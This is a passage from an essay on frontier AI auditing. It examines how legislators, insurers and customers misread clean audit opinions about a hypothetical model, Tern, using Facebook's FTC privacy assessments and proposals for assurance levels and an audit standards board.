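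An inference about the whole company is harder to correct, because readers can't tell that something is missing from a report unless they already know it exists. The FTC's staff thought to ask about Facebook's acquisitions because they knew about them. A legislator who didn't know that the developer had a more capable version of Tern, used only by its employees, would have no reason to ask about it.

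The date is in plain sight, but readers may still assume that little has changed unless the opinion also has an expiry date.

Reasonable assurance should make fraud less likely, so readers are partly right to think the auditor would have caught a deception. They go wrong when they conclude that fraud is impossible, a degree of confidence that Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-4.

Readers can easily overlook that the auditor said nothing about the release. If the developer announced the release and the clean opinion on the same day, many people would assume that the auditor had approved the release.

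Of the three readers, the insurer can most easily correct its mistakes, because it can question the developer, ask for more work and write conditions into the policy. A customer mostly has to rely on the summary. A legislator's mistake could do the most damage if it became law, for example through immunity like the kind California considered.

None of the three is an intended user of the Tern report. The auditor could restrict the report to the board and the regulator, as PwC did with its own, but a restriction doesn't stop the company from publicising a good result. In 2013 Facebook told the press that its first assessment confirmed its privacy controls were working as intended.

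### Whether better reports change what readers understand

Auditors could use plainer wording. Instead of "fairly stated in all material respects", Tern's auditor could write that the developer reported the two results correctly, apart from errors too small to change the regulator's decision. There is some evidence that wording matters. American accountants changed the format of the standard audit report in the late 1980s, and Miller, Reed and Strawser surveyed loan officers about the old and new versions. The change altered the loan officers' views on some issues but not on others. Loan officers read audit reports as part of their job, so ordinary customers may react differently.

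Longer reports give careful readers more detail. PwC's 2017 report ran to more than 50 pages and listed the controls, the tests and the results, but the FTC still had to ask about its scope. The public saw even less because of the redactions. Brundage and colleagues want a standard structure for AI audit reports, with sections on scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. This would help readers find the scope and compare reports. But the proposal would also let developers and auditors publish a summary or a redacted version and keep the full report for boards, executives and sometimes regulators, so the people most likely to misread a clean opinion would get the least detail.

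Labelled levels of assurance, such as the AALs, address a different mistake, that of treating a three-week review and a two-year investigation as equally convincing. But some readers may take the level as a grade for the developer. Tern could pass an AAL-1 audit and fail an AAL-3 audit without changing, yet a customer might think "3" was the better result. The auditor should therefore print the level and the verdict together, as in "AAL-1: no material errors found".

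An auditor can also state what the opinion leaves out. For Tern, this might read:

> We did not assess whether Tern is safe or whether the developer should release it. We did not examine any other model or the security of the weights. Our opinion does not cover changes after 1 March. We could have missed a deliberate deception.

This directly contradicts all five inferences, and it is short enough for a developer's summary. Exclusions can fail, though, if readers have a reason to ignore them. PwC had excluded legal compliance, but the shareholders' lawyers attached its first report to their complaint and still described PwC as certifying that Facebook satisfied the FTC's order. This is weak evidence, because the lawyers benefited from a broad reading and the assessor did have to explain how the controls met the order's requirements.

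Auditors might change readers' impressions more by reporting weaknesses prominently. The consulting firm Protiviti (2021) carried out the first assessment under Facebook's stricter order, which covered six months and had to identify gaps and weaknesses. Protiviti concluded that "substantial additional work" was necessary. The news service MLex headlined its article *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Protti (2021), Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, wrote that the agreement had already improved virtually every aspect of the company's approach to privacy. Readers of the news could see that the programme had improved and was still not good enough, which they could hardly have learned from a certificate. But Protiviti also worked under different rules and reached a different conclusion, so the format doesn't explain all of the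 difference.

A researcher could test these remedies fairly cheaply by randomly assigning people to read the Tern opinion in its standard form, in plainer words, with a level label, at greater length or with the exclusions. Everyone would then answer the same questions, such as whether the auditor had found Tern safe. If 60% of people wrongly said yes after reading the standard version, the researcher would need about 390 people in each group, or about 2,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 50%. Repeating the experiment with an opinion that gave limited instead of reasonable assurance would show whether readers noticed the difference. The study should also include people who had seen only the developer's summary, since many readers will learn about the opinion that way. Customers would be easy to recruit, but too few legislators may be willing to take part.

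### Whether to correct readers or raise auditors' duties

Quick's review of research on the expectation gap distinguishes two main responses. The defensive response is to correct the public's view of what auditors do, while the constructive response is to change what auditors do to bring it closer to what people want.

Supporters of the defensive response can point out that some expectations are impossible to meet. No auditor can promise that Tern will never help anyone build a weapon, and a law that demanded such a promise would drive away careful auditors and leave the work to reckless ones. More duties also cost money. An audit that searched for every hidden test run might take months, and a developer could skip a voluntary audit. Teaching people what an audit involves is cheaper. Researchers have studied whether university courses in auditing narrow the gap, but even if they do, few of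 Tern's customers will ever take one.

Supporters of the constructive response distrust a profession that blames its readers. Quick notes that the auditing profession has said the gap exists because users and the public misperceive auditing. Auditors have an interest in this explanation because it does not require them to do more. ACCA itself accepts that the public wants auditors to do more, and its proposals cover others as well as readers. It says audit firms should act on what inspectors find, regulators should encourage a culture of quality instead of mere compliance, and standard-setters should write clearer standards.

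For frontier AI, the choice between correcting readers' expectations and expanding the audit should depend on whether auditors could reasonably meet those expectations. Auditors should tell readers plainly that a clean opinion can't rule out a catastrophe. But they shouldn't use a disclaimer to avoid work they could do, such as checking whether a developer reported its incidents on time. If the public already assumes that auditors perform a check, and they can perform it at a tolerable cost, the standard should usually require it.

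Another weakness of disclaimers is that Tern's auditor could keep adding exclusions until the report, though still accurate, covered almost nothing. Readers would understand the audit better without learning any more about Tern. The modest safeguard in ISAE 3000 against selective reporting may not prevent this, because a developer and its auditor may both prefer a narrow engagement.

### The charge that weak audits lend false credibility

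Some critics think a weak audit is worse than none. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that current approaches to AI auditing "can be actively harmful". They write that internal audits easily turn into "safety-washing", in which a company makes itself look safer than it is. In their view, industry-led audits lack credibility and undermine other efforts. They also think a fixed standard that developers adopt today is unlikely to be sufficient in a year.

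A weak audit can do harm if it leads readers to drop their own checks. Suppose 500 of 1,000 safety cases contain material errors, and customers' own checks catch 60% of the faulty ones. Without audits, 200 faulty cases get past the customers. If auditors also catch 60% and customers keep up their checks, only 80 get past both, assuming the two kinds of check are independent. If customers drop their checks because they trust the auditors, 200 get through again, so the audits have achieved nothing. If customers drop their checks and the auditors catch only half of the faulty cases, 250 get through, which is 50 more than without audits.

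Brundage and colleagues are more hopeful and recommend that frontier developers start with AAL-1 audits now. But they share some of the critics' fears and warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. They want governments to set up a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published studies of audit quality.

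Manheim and colleagues propose a similar institution, an AI Audit Standards Board that would keep audit standards up to date and have auditors examine how developers build their models as well as the finished product. The two groups largely agree that an outside body should oversee audits, but they differ more over how much good current audits do in the meantime. Auditing models now gives auditors practice and uncovers real errors, as METR's review of Anthropic's survey did. It also lets developers advertise clean results before the public understands how little a low level of assurance can establish.

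An assessment can lend false credibility even when a government orders it. The FTC approved Facebook's assessor and specified what the reports had to contain, and the company still received three clean opinions. It is harder to show that those opinions did any damage. Few users could have relied on the 2017 report, which was confidential until after the scandal. The FTC is more likely to have been misled. It received clean reports in 2013, 2015 and 2017, and confirmed that it was investigating the Cambridge Analytica affair only in March 2018, after the misuse had become public. It might have investigated sooner without the clean opinions, but the alternative might have been no assessor and no reports at all.
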